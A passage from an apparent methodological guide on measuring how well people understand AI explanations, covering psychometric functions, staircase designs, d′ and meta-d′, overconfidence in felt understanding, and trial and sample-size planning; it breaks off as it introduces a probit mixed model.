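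Even if sensitivity is the same when reviewers judge outputs one at a time, a forced-choice score can't show where they will set the criterion. Someone who finds the wrong output in 92% of pairs has a d′ of about 2. Judging the same outputs singly with a criterion of zero, they would catch 84% of the wrong ones and flag 16% of the correct ones. With a criterion of 1, they would flag only 2% of the correct outputs but miss half of the wrong ones.

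## Varying the difficulty: psychometric functions

Any accuracy score depends on how hard the items were. Suppose reviewers see two versions of a report written by a model, exactly one of which contains a wrong figure, and have to pick the wrong version. If the figure is wildly wrong, nearly everyone finds it with or without an explanation. If it is off by a tiny amount, people can only guess. An explanation can improve the score only between these extremes, as in this invented example:

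| Size of the error | Right answers without an explanation | Right answers with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 55% |
| 10% | 52% | 67% |
| 15% | 59% | 84% |
| 20% | 74% | 94% |
| 40% | 98% | 98% |

A researcher who used errors of 15% would report a gain of 25 points, and one who used errors of 40% would report none. The gain still depends on the size of the error after the scores are converted to d′. It is about 1.1 for errors of 15% and 0.2 for errors of 5%.

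### The curve and its parameters

Psychologists who study perception deal with this by testing people at several levels of difficulty and fitting a curve to the results. The curve is called a psychometric function:

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x; α, β)

Here x is the strength of what people have to detect, such as the size of the error, and ψ(x) is the share of correct answers. F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the rest of the formula rescales it to lie between a floor and a ceiling. A common choice for F is the logistic curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − α))). The table above uses this curve with γ = 0.5, λ = 0.02 and β = 0.3, with α = 20 for people without an explanation and α = 12 for people with one.

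The guess rate, γ, is the floor of the psychometric function. In a forced-choice task, it is usually 1 divided by the number of options, as Wichmann and Hill explain in *The Psychometric Function II*. In a yes-or-no task, it is the false-alarm rate. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* sets it to zero for such tasks, but that would be a poor assumption for reviewers who flag one in five correct outputs.

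The lapse rate, λ, is the gap between the curve's ceiling and 100%. People sometimes miss even an obvious error because they looked away or pressed the wrong button. Someone who pays no attention on 5% of two-option trials still gets half of those right by luck, so their curve levels off at 97.5%, as *Psychophysical measurements in children* notes, and λ is 2.5%. Mistakes on the easiest items in a study aren't always lapses, because those items may still be fairly hard. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* therefore counts only the mistakes that remain where the curve has levelled off. In a study of explanations, people who have misunderstood a heatmap may also get the easiest items wrong, and researchers can't tell them apart from inattentive people using the fitted curve.

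The threshold, α, is the value of x at which accuracy is halfway between the floor and the ceiling (74% in the example). Many researchers instead define the threshold as the difficulty at which people reach a fixed accuracy, such as 75%. The slope, β, describes how quickly accuracy rises around the threshold.

In the example, the explanation lowers the threshold from 20% to 12%, so people with the explanation find errors of 12% as reliably as people without it find errors of 20%. Measured this way, the benefit doesn't depend on which error sizes the researcher tested, as long as they cover the rising part of both curves. The researcher can also compare these thresholds with the sizes of the model's real errors. If almost all of them are larger than 40%, reviewers don't need the explanation, but if most are between 10% and 20%, it could help a lot.

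A single shift fully describes the benefit only when the two curves have the same shape. An explanation might help people find subtle errors but confuse some people so badly that they miss obvious ones. The curves would then cross, and researchers should report both.

In yes-or-no tasks, the threshold can also move because the criterion has moved. Suppose a reviewer's d′ for an error of x% is x/10, and the reviewer flags 20% of correct outputs. They will flag outputs with an 8.4% error half the time. If they become more willing to flag outputs and their false-alarm rate rises to 40%, they will flag outputs with a 2.5% error half the time, even though their sensitivity hasn't changed. Researchers can avoid this by using forced choice or by defining the threshold as the error size at which d′ reaches 1, which is 10% in both cases.

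### Choosing a scale of difficulty

Several things can serve as x:

| Scale | How the task gets harder | A problem with it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The explanation matches less of what drives the model | Nobody knows the exact faithfulness of most real explanations |
| Gap between two items | The two options produce more similar responses in the model | People may not be able to see what makes the responses differ |
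| Subtlety of a planted error | The mistake that researchers put into the output gets smaller | Many mistakes, such as a bad argument, have no obvious size |
| Viewing time | People see the output for fewer seconds | Reading the explanation uses up some of the time |

Faithfulness is a property of the explanation, so researchers can't plot a comparison curve for people who see no explanation. A threshold on this scale measures how faithful an explanation has to be before people can use it, not how much the explanation helps them.

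The experiment with partly covered photographs provides an example of a gap between two items. Zimmermann and colleagues measured the gap as the difference in the unit's activation between the two copies, divided by its activation for the uncovered photograph. People tended to choose correctly more often when this relative difference was larger.

When items have no natural measure of difficulty, researchers can compute one. *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology* (2024) fitted curves to experts' judgments of blood cells, with a model's uncertainty about each image on the x-axis and 200 cases sorted into 12 levels. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used the similarity between pictures to predict how often people would choose the picture that activates a unit. The predictions averaged 99% for the easiest units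 in two networks and about 60% for the hardest, and 236 people then scored close to those figures. The difficulty scale must not come from the scores of the people being tested, because the curve would then rise regardless of what they had understood.

A scale is also useless if the answers don't depend on it. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 language models questions such as whether it is wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room. A rule scored each action from −3 to 3 according to how much it would help. The models' answers depended on whether the score was negative, but hardly on its size, and a single step predicted them as well as a smooth curve. Thresholds seemed well determined for 21 models, but for nine of these the share of "yes" answers never reached one half, so the threshold existed only on the fitted curve. People could respond this way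 too, so researchers should plot the raw scores before they trust a fitted threshold.

### Fixed levels and staircases

The simplest method is to choose the difficulty levels in advance. Researchers run a small pilot to find items that range from nearly impossible to nearly always answered correctly, then choose five or more levels across that range. Each participant gets the same number of items at each level, in a random order. The researchers calculate the share of correct answers at each level and find the parameters of the psychometric function that make the observed answers most likely.

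Most items should be near the threshold, but some should be very easy, because without easy items researchers can't tell a low ceiling from a curve that is still rising. *ALINE* (2025), a method in which a neural network chooses the next trial, picked items near the estimated threshold when set to measure threshold and slope. When set to measure guess and lapse rates, it picked items at the extremes, where a mistake is more likely to be random.

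A staircase instead adjusts the difficulty to each person's answers. With pairs of reports, it could work like this:

1. Start with an obvious error, such as 40%.
2. After two right answers in a row, make the error one step smaller.
3. After any wrong answer, make it one step larger.
4. Record each reversal, where the error size stops shrinking and starts to grow, or the other way round.
5. Take large steps until the fourth reversal and small ones for the next eight to twelve, a common practice according to *PSYCHOACOUSTICS*.
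6. Average the error sizes at the later reversals to estimate the threshold.

The staircase settles where a step down is as likely as a step up. If p is the chance of a right answer, the chance of two in a row is p², which equals one half when p is about 71%. Requiring three in a row raises the target to 79%. *Preferred auditory temporal processing regimes and auditory-motor synchronization* instead made the task one step harder after each right answer and three steps easier after each wrong one. These steps balance when p = 3(1 − p), which gives 75%.

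More elaborate methods continually estimate how likely each possible threshold is and use those estimates to choose the next item. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* describes QUEST as the landmark method of this kind and cites later ones that also estimate the slope.

One careless answer can send a staircase back to easier items and distort the result. In simulations, *Psychophysics with children* found that lapses biased a threshold from a curve fitted to all the trials less than they biased the average of the reversals or the QUEST estimate. This was true even when the researchers fixed the curve's lapse rate at zero. Effort can also affect the curve. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that larger rewards make the curve steeper and lapses rarer, so researchers should pay every group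 the same.

Staircases suit tones and flashes better than explanations. A listener can hear the same tone hundreds of times, but a reviewer who has found a planted error will remember it, so researchers need a large stock of items at every level. People also learn about the model during the test, so their threshold shifts. And if an explanation teaches a general rule, the same person can't later complete a staircase without knowing it. For most studies of explanations, fixed levels and separate groups are probably better.

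### Recognising a face from a few pixels

*A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019) was an early comparison of heatmaps at several levels of difficulty. In it, 62 people judged online whether faces looked angry or happy. They saw only the pixels that a heatmap ranked as most important to a model that classified emotions. The share of the picture shown varied over ten levels, from 5% to 60%. Each participant judged ten faces at every level with each of three heatmap methods, for a total of 300 judgments per person.

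Accuracy was about 20% when few pixels were visible, and everyone recognised the emotion when 60% were visible. In between, people did best with guided backpropagation and worst with the simplest method, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the output. The gap was widest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. A study that showed 60% of every picture would have found no difference. Biessmann and Refiano also gave the masked pictures to the model, and its accuracy did not rank the three methods consistently.

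However, the experiment tested whether people could recognise the emotion, not whether they understood the model, which classified only 59% of the faces correctly. A method that preserved the outlines of the eyes and mouth could have performed best regardless of which features the model used.

Participants could answer "I don't know", which is why accuracy could fall so far below 50%. With few pixels visible, almost twice as many people gave an answer with guided backpropagation as with the simplest method. Some of guided backpropagation's advantage may come from people being more willing to answer. The same willingness could explain why people using it repeated the model's mistakes more often, which Biessmann and Refiano interpret as a harmful bias towards the model. A forced choice would have removed this ambiguity.

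Each face always went from few pixels to many, so people could remember what they had seen a moment earlier. They also saw the same ten faces with all three methods. The random order of the trials makes the comparison between methods reasonably fair, but these repeated views make it hard to estimate how many pixels someone would need to recognise a new face.

### Harder photographs for the same units

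*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether units are easier to understand in larger models or in models trained on more pictures. Participants chose which of two photographs activates a unit more strongly. The study covered 767 units from nine vision models and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. About 76,000 responses passed the quality checks.

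People chose correctly about 80% of the time for each model when the reference images were photographs, and less often when they were artificial images. Neither larger models nor more training data produced a clear improvement, and people did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, a model from almost a decade earlier.

These pairs were as easy as the researchers could make them, because the photographs came from the extremes of each unit's activation. For two of the models, they repeated the test with less extreme photographs, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at the lower ones. With artificial reference images, accuracy was close to chance at the 99th percentile. The researchers didn't test these images at the lower percentiles, because scores with them had been fairly low even on the easiest pairs.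 In a set of a million pictures, about 10,000 activate a unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile. The score of 80% therefore applies to a very small part of what a unit responds to.

Units that people understood well on the easiest pairs were not always among the best understood on harder ones, so a ranking of units at one level of difficulty may be wrong at another. The ranking of models could also change with difficulty, since the researchers compared all nine only on the easiest pairs. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) replaced the participants with a computer program, which often scored close to perfect on the easiest pairs, leaving little room for differences between units to appear.

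The harder test may be unfair, because its reference images still came from the extremes. A unit could respond strongly to dogs and moderately to cars, and the references would then show only dogs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel checked the distribution of activations for 15 units and found a single smooth hump for each, with no separate peak for the strongest pictures. But a smooth hump doesn't show that the pictures have the same content across the range, and the 15 units came from GoogLeNet, which wasn't one of the two models in the harder test. Using reference images from the same percentile as the test photographs would show how much of the drop came from the choice of examples.

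### How faithful a heatmap has to be

Baer and colleagues varied the faithfulness of the explanation itself. Their 200 participants saw wavy lines, each made by adding a peak or a valley to a random curve. A simulated AI put lines with an added peak in class A and lines with an added valley in class B. The random curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed a heatmap to find the added one.

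The fully faithful heatmap was centred on the added feature. For the other groups, the researchers moved it sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the feature. Each person saw heatmaps at only one level, in 20 practice trials and then 20 scored ones. The heatmap showed where to look but not whether the feature was a peak or a valley, so people still had to work out the rule.

| Faithfulness | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the rule correctly |
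|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% faithfulness than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the margin of error for accuracy at 85% ran from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher than at 100%. Baer and colleagues could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more between 70% and 55%.

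They suggest a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%. But the flat part of the results is weak evidence for a sudden drop, because average accuracy at 70% was already within five points of guessing and could not fall much further. Above 70%, accuracy fell by similar amounts at each step (6.6 and 8.1 points), so a steady decline fits about as well.

The data also don't show where the threshold is. If the threshold is halfway between guessing and a ceiling of 69%, it falls at 59.5% accuracy, which a straight line between the results puts at about 79% faithfulness. If it is the level at which people get 75% right, no group reached that accuracy. Four averages, each with a margin of error of about four to seven points, can't determine the threshold, slope and ceiling together. Testing more faithfulness levels between 70% and 100% would help, as Baer and colleagues recommend.

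The averages also hide a split between participants. With fully faithful heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants scored at least 80%, while many of the others stayed near 50%. At 70% and 55% faithfulness, nobody scored above 75%. The spread of scores in these two groups was hardly larger than the standard deviation of about 11 points expected from guessing on 20 trials, so most of these participants were probably guessing. Lower faithfulness seems to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

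An averaged curve can have a shape that no individual's curve has. For example, each person might get 95% right when faithfulness is above their own limit and guess when it is below. If these limits are spread between 70% and 100%, the group's average declines gradually as faithfulness falls, although each person's accuracy drops all at once. The slope of the averaged curve then measures how much people's limits differ, not how gradually anyone loses understanding.

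Fitting a curve for each person would require testing them at several levels of heatmap faithfulness. But someone who learned the rule from faithful heatmaps could still use it when the heatmaps got worse, so the order of the levels would affect the result. Researchers could train everyone with faithful heatmaps and then mix the levels in the scored trials. That would test how well people use a flawed explanation once they know the rule, rather than whether they can learn the rule from one.

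Every group saw heatmaps, so the study also can't show whether the least faithful ones were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place.

People's descriptions of the rule only partly matched their scores. Of the 23 people who scored at least 80% with fully faithful heatmaps, 12 described the peaks and valleys, nine described something else and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to recognise the shapes without being able to describe them. At 85% faithfulness, 17 people described the rule correctly, but only eight scored 80% or more. Some of these descriptions may have been lucky guesses or vague, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct. Across all four groups, 23 people described the heatmap but not the line beneath it, so they may not have understood how to use the heatmap.

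Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell much less than their scores. With fully faithful heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at 70% faithfulness and 37% at 55%. Accuracy correlated with the five ratings at 0.28 to 0.43 in the fully faithful group, and mostly near zero in the others. At the two lowest levels, differences in accuracy were mostly luck, so no rating could have tracked them. The result at 85% is more informative, because some people in that group could predict the AI well and most of the ratings still didn't distinguish them from the rest.

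## Comparing felt understanding with measured understanding

Researchers often use clarity ratings as a substitute for prediction tests because participants can rate an explanation in a few seconds, while a prediction test takes much longer. But ratings and performance can vary independently. In the study by Baer and colleagues, they varied together only when the heatmaps were fully faithful. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, most decision-makers preferred the kind of explanation that helped them less with the AI's errors.

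A rating of understanding has no right answer. Two people who know the same things about a model may rate their understanding 3 and 6 out of 7 because one has a stricter idea of what understanding means. They may also have different questions in mind. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works may just want to connect it to a phone, not learn about short-range radio. Someone who claims to understand a loan-scoring AI may likewise mean that they can read its output.

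Ratings are still worth collecting alongside a test. People who wrongly believe they understand a model may stop looking for its mistakes, and researchers can identify these people only by comparing their ratings with their test scores.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overrate their understanding of everyday things. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings were lower afterwards.

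Rozenblit and Keil called people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand something the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta. People can easily check whether they know a capital, but they may not know what a complete explanation of a zipper would contain. They may also mistake knowing the names of the parts for knowing how they work together.

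*Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered studies in which trying to explain one thing also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood other things. After trying to explain how a zipper works, for example, people also reported knowing less about how snow forms. This challenges researchers' usual assumption that writing an explanation reveals the gaps in a person's knowledge of that item. Part of the drop may come from people becoming more modest in general, so a lower rating after explaining doesn't show that someone has found the specific gaps in their knowledge.

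### Testing the illusion with an AI's loan predictions

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people who use AI explanations. Participants played private lenders and saw loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The AI based its estimates on seven facts about the request. A method called SHAP calculated how many percentage points each fact added to or subtracted from the average risk of 32%, and participants saw these effects in a spreadsheet.

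Forty people took part over video with a moderator, and 107 took part online alone. They explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, described the AI's behaviour in writing, answered eight prediction questions and saw their results. In six questions they predicted which of five ranges the AI's estimate would fall into, and in the other two they predicted which of three requests would get the highest or lowest estimate. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each step.

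| Average rating after | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the AI's estimates without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Describing the AI's behaviour | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

People answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly with a moderator and 2.66 online, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing in either setting. Although they got about two-thirds of the questions wrong, answering them did not significantly lower people's ratings of their own understanding. Most of the online group revised their ratings only when they saw their scores. The online group was more confident in its answers than the moderated group, despite getting slightly fewer right.

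It is less clear that the first ratings were too high. Chromik and colleagues defined a 4 as understanding the relative importance of each fact, and someone can understand that but still choose the wrong range. Participants' answers were off by 1.1 to 1.2 ranges on average, compared with 1.7 for guessing, so they had learned something. A poor score on a hard test might lower even a fair rating. Because everyone had seen the explanations before the test, the study can't show how much they improved people's predictions.

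### Confidence on every answer

Researchers can learn more by asking for confidence on every trial, because they can then compare each rating with whether the answer was right. This adds little work. Zimmermann and colleagues, in their comparison of nine vision models, let people choose a picture and one of three confidence levels with a single key press.

*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) distinguishes a person's overall confidence from how well that confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. GPT-4's explanations made Hong and Roth's participants more confident on average but hardly more accurate. This is a change in overall confidence, and it doesn't show whether participants were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

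Suppose two groups of reviewers each judge 1,000 outputs, half of which are wrong. Both groups have a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0, so each makes 841 correct judgments and 159 mistakes. Each group also reports high confidence in 523 of its judgments.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 500 | 440 |
| Right, low confidence | 341 | 401 |
| Mistaken, high confidence | 23 | 83 |
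| Mistaken, low confidence | 136 | 76 |

Group A is highly confident in 59% of its right judgments and 14% of its mistakes. Group B is highly confident in 52% of both. The two groups have the same accuracy, sensitivity, criterion and average confidence, so a study that reported only those measures would not show the difference.

An overseer deciding whether to accept a model's output needs to know when to ask for a second check. Suppose an expert who never errs rechecks every low-confidence judgment, 477 in each group. The expert corrects 136 of group A's 159 mistakes but only 76 of group B's 159, no more than rechecking 477 randomly chosen judgments would correct.

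### Calculating meta-d′

The usual formula for d′ doesn't work if the two shares of high-confidence answers are treated as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Fleming and Lau explain that when the evidence for each kind of case follows a bell curve of equal width, the evidence behind right and wrong answers doesn't follow such curves.

In the example, Group A flags an output when the evidence is above 0 and reports high confidence when it is above 1 or below −1. If the group became more willing to report high confidence and moved the confidence cut-offs to 0.5 and −0.5, it would be highly confident in 82% of its correct judgments and 42% of its mistakes. The formula's result would fall from 1.30 to 1.12, although the group's confidence would still be based on the same evidence. Task difficulty also affects the result, because people who have to guess can't know which guesses will be right.

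Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed meta-d′ to deal with both problems. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings a person gave. An ideal observer bases confidence on all the evidence used for the answer.

Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, give the full method. If the ideal observer's cut-off for a high-confidence flag is k, the shares of flags that come with high confidence are

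correct flags: Φ(d′/2 − k) / Φ(d′/2 − c)

mistaken flags: Φ(−d′/2 − k) / Φ(−d′/2 − c)

With a d′ of 2, a c of 0 and a k of 1, these give group A's 59% and 14%. Similar formulas cover the outputs that the observer accepts. To estimate meta-d′, researchers do the following:

1. Calculate d′ and c from the person's answers, ignoring confidence.
2. Count how often the person used each confidence level for hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections.
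3. Search for the d′ and confidence cut-offs that make those counts most likely, keeping the ratio of c to d′ the same as in step 1.
4. Take the d′ from this search as meta-d′, and divide it by the d′ from step 1.

Maniscalco's *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'* provides free MATLAB and Python code for estimating meta-d′. Group A has a meta-d′ of 2 with either set of cut-offs, so its ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1. Group B's meta-d′ and ratio are both 0. Most people fall somewhere between the two groups. Maniscalco and Lau simulated someone with a d′ of 2 whose confidence came from a noisier copy of the evidence. The resulting meta-d′ was 1.07, a ratio of just over a half.

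Researchers should report meta-d′ as well as the ratio meta-d′/d′. If an explanation raises d′ from 1 to 2 and meta-d′ stays at 1, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.5. Judged by the ratio alone, the explanation would look harmful, even though people make fewer mistakes.

Neither number shows how often people will ask for help. With the cut-offs at 0.5 and −0.5, group A would send only 242 judgments to the expert, who would correct 92 of the 159 mistakes instead of 136. Meta-d′ would still be 2, so researchers also need to report how often people were unsure.

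An overseer may care most about confidence in the outputs that reviewers accept, because those include the errors they missed. Researchers can calculate meta-d′ separately for accepted and flagged outputs, but Maniscalco and Lau warn that the two can differ only because the evidence varies more for one kind of case. A real difference in confidence can also make the evidence seem to vary more for one kind of case when researchers draw an ROC curve from ratings. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to shift people's criterion by some means other than ratings, such as changing the rewards.

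### Trial counts and disputes about the ratio

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, advises at least 100 trials per person, and 400 for studying differences between individuals. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, suggests a minimum of 400. Guggenmos found that even with 400 to 600 trials, the measures' reliability (how well two halves of a person's data agree) was only about 0.4 when people got 60% right, compared with about 0.8 when they got 80% right.

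With too few trials, the ratio can take values that make little sense. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, 4% of people had a negative ratio and 10% had one above 1.5. Tests of explanations usually have far fewer than 200 trials. Baer and colleagues scored 20 per person, and Zimmermann and colleagues used 40. A hierarchical model, which estimates the whole group together and pulls extreme individual estimates towards the average, can make better use of such data, but it can't provide a trustworthy score for each person.

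Dividing by d′ only partly corrects the ratio for differences in task difficulty. In a large public collection of confidence data, Guggenmos found that the ratio fell by about 0.08 for each unit increase in d′, from a typical value of about 0.8. With the hierarchical model, it fell by 0.19. In simulations, the ratio also dropped towards zero when performance was near chance, as it often is in tests of explanations. An explanation that changes d′ could therefore change the ratio without affecting how well people judge their own answers.

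Rahnev compared 17 measures and found none free of such problems, but still considers the ratio a good default. Most of the measures also had poor test-retest reliability, so a person's score on one day is a weak predictor of their score on another.

Researchers also disagree about what a low ratio means. Fleming and Lau read a ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the evidence between the answer and the confidence rating. Rahnev cautions that a ratio below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that evidence was lost. Someone whose standard for "high confidence" drifts from trial to trial will also get a lower ratio, as Fleming and Lau note.

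The method also assumes that all items are about equally hard. If people are sure about the easy items and unsure about the hard ones, meta-d′ will be higher than it would be on items of equal difficulty. Recognising hard items is useful to an overseer, but groups can be compared only if they judge the same items.

### When the AI's confidence tracks its errors

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) asked how much it helps people when an AI is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Their result is about the AI's confidence, not the person's.

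In their model, a person who is right with probability p sees advice from an AI with accuracy a. The AI's confidence follows one bell curve when it is right and another when it is wrong, after a conversion to log-odds, and d is the distance between the curves in standard deviations. The person follows the AI whenever its confidence implies a better chance of being right than p. The person's final accuracy is then

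p[aΦ(r) + (1 − a)Φ(r + d)] + a[1 − Φ(r)]

where r = [logit(p) − logit(a)]/d − d/2 and logit(x) = ln[x/(1 − x)]. The first term covers cases where the person keeps their own answer, and the second covers cases where they correctly follow the AI.

Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. On each of 100 trials, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, could then change their answer, and finally learned the right one. Each person worked with one of five simulated AIs. In the table, the tracking score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer from the AI came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The last column gives the formula's result for someone who is right 55% of the time without help.

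| AI's accuracy | AI's tracking score | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

The AI that was right only 55% of the time helped people more than three AIs that were right 66% of the time. Its confidence showed almost perfectly which answers to accept. Someone who accepted those answers and was right on 55% of the remaining cases would be right about 80% of the time overall.

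The experiment included no explanations, and people could gain this benefit without knowing anything about how the AI worked. An explanation that conveys how sure the AI is could improve decisions in the same way, so a study of understanding should also show the comparison group the AI's confidence.

A tracking score of 0.99 is also unusually good, and feedback after every trial made it easy to learn when to trust the AI. The advantage disappears if people are only guessing, because they should then always follow the more accurate AI. The advantage may be uncommon among real models. Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and tracking score on a reading test across 102 versions of older open language models, including Llama-2, so more accurate models usually had more informative confidence too.

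## How many people, trials and items a study needs

The reviewers who saw explanation A flagged 80% of the wrong outputs and 40% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of 1.10. If they had judged a different handful of outputs, luck alone would have changed those rates. The approximate variance of d′ shows how much the score is likely to move:

Var(d′) ≈ H(1 − H) / [N₁ φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [N₀ φ(z(F))²]

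N₁ is the number of wrong outputs a reviewer judges, N₀ is the number of correct ones, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. H(1 − H)/N₁ is the variance of a proportion, and dividing by φ² converts it to the scale of d′. The curve is low near its ends, so d′ is much less certain when rates are close to 0% or 100%.

With H = 0.80 and F = 0.40, the two terms are 2.04/N₁ and 1.61/N₀. With five outputs of each kind, the variance is 0.73 and the standard error, its square root, is 0.85. The standard error falls to 0.30 with 40 of each kind and 0.19 with 100. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (Vuorre, 2017) includes a real example from a memory experiment, in which one person judged 300 words, half of which they had seen before, and had a d′ of 1.38 with a standard error of 0.15.

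The formula is only a rough guide when there are few trials. *The sampling distribution of d'* (Miller, 1996) calculates the exact answer by listing every possible number of hits and false alarms with its probability. For the reviewer with five outputs of each kind, this method with the log-linear correction gives a standard error of 0.74 and an average score of 1.00, so the correction makes d′ look more certain and slightly too low. *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices* (Suero, Privado and Botella, 2017) found in simulations that the approximate formula can greatly overestimate the variance when researchers put observed rates into it, and recommends Miller's method.

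### Ten or twenty trials per person

If a reviewer judges ten outputs and gets a d′ of 1.10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 2.8, so the reviewer could be guessing or excellent. With 20 outputs, the interval is about −0.1 to 2.3, which still includes guessing (a d′ of 0). *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) gave each participant only eight loan requests. A study with so few trials per person can compare groups, but it can't show which participants understood the explanations.

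If people have a true hit rate of 80% and a true false-alarm rate of 40%, about 39% of those who judge five outputs of each kind will get exactly 0% or 100% on at least one of these rates. Their scores will then depend on how the researcher handles perfect rates. In Miller's example, people with a true d′ of 2.5 judge eight cases of each kind. Their average score is 2.4 if the researcher replaces a count of zero with 0.5, 4.6 if the replacement is 0.0001, and 1.9 if the researcher discards results with perfect rates. Miller found that the usual confidence interval for one person is accurate with at least 50 to 100 trials of each kind.

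A study can still measure a group's average with short tests, because luck partly cancels out across people. The table shows the smallest gain in d′ that a study comparing two separate groups has an 80% chance of detecting. The values come from the approximate formula with the rates above, assuming a standard deviation of 0.42 in people's true d′, as in Vuorre's memory data. They don't account for differences between items.

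| Trials per person | Standard error of one person's d′ | Detectable gain, 50 people per group | Detectable gain, 100 people per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 80 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

A study with 100 people per group and 20 trials each can detect the same gain as one with 50 people per group and 80 trials each, using half as many judgments. Going beyond about 80 trials per person improves a comparison of groups very little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between people.

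Studies that correlate individual d′ scores with other measures need more trials per person. On the same assumptions, with 20 trials each, only about a third of the variation in d′ between people reflects real differences in sensitivity. If felt understanding had a true correlation of 0.5 with sensitivity, the observed correlation would be about 0.29, and researchers might wrongly conclude that people have little idea of how well they understand the model.

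Miller also simulated 5,000 experiments to measure how often unequal numbers of trials create a false difference. Each experiment compared 20 people who judged 20 cases of each kind with 20 people who judged 80 of each. Everyone had the same true d′, 2.56, but the group with fewer cases scored significantly higher in 8.8% of experiments instead of the expected 2.5%. The same false difference could appear in a study of explanations if people who have to read them finish fewer trials than people who don't.

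### Why pooling people biases d′

Adding up everyone's hits and false alarms to calculate a single d′ doesn't solve the problem of having only a few trials per person. The result is precise but usually too low, as with the two people in the face-recognition test whose averaged rates gave 1.8 instead of 2. The error can also make an explanation seem to have an effect that it doesn't have.

Suppose every reviewer has a d′ of 1.5. Without an explanation, everyone has a criterion of 0 and flags 77% of wrong outputs and 23% of correct ones. The explanation makes half of them trusting, with a criterion of 0.8, and the other half suspicious, with a criterion of −0.8. The trusting reviewers now flag 48% of wrong outputs and 6% of correct ones, and the suspicious reviewers flag 94% and 52%. Pooling the two groups gives rates of 71% and 29%, and a d′ of 1.11. The explanation appears to have reduced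 sensitivity by a quarter, although it hasn't changed anyone's ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones.

Recruiting more people doesn't remove this bias, because the pooled rates converge to 71% and 29%. The bias can also make an explanation look more helpful than it is. If people's criteria are much more similar with the explanation than without it, pooled d′ will rise even though nobody's sensitivity has changed.

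Calculating d′ for each person and averaging the results avoids this problem, but in short tests the average depends on the correction for perfect rates. Fitting one model to all the judgments at once avoids both problems.

### One model for all the judgments

A probit mixed model predicts the probability, P, that a particular person flags a particular output:

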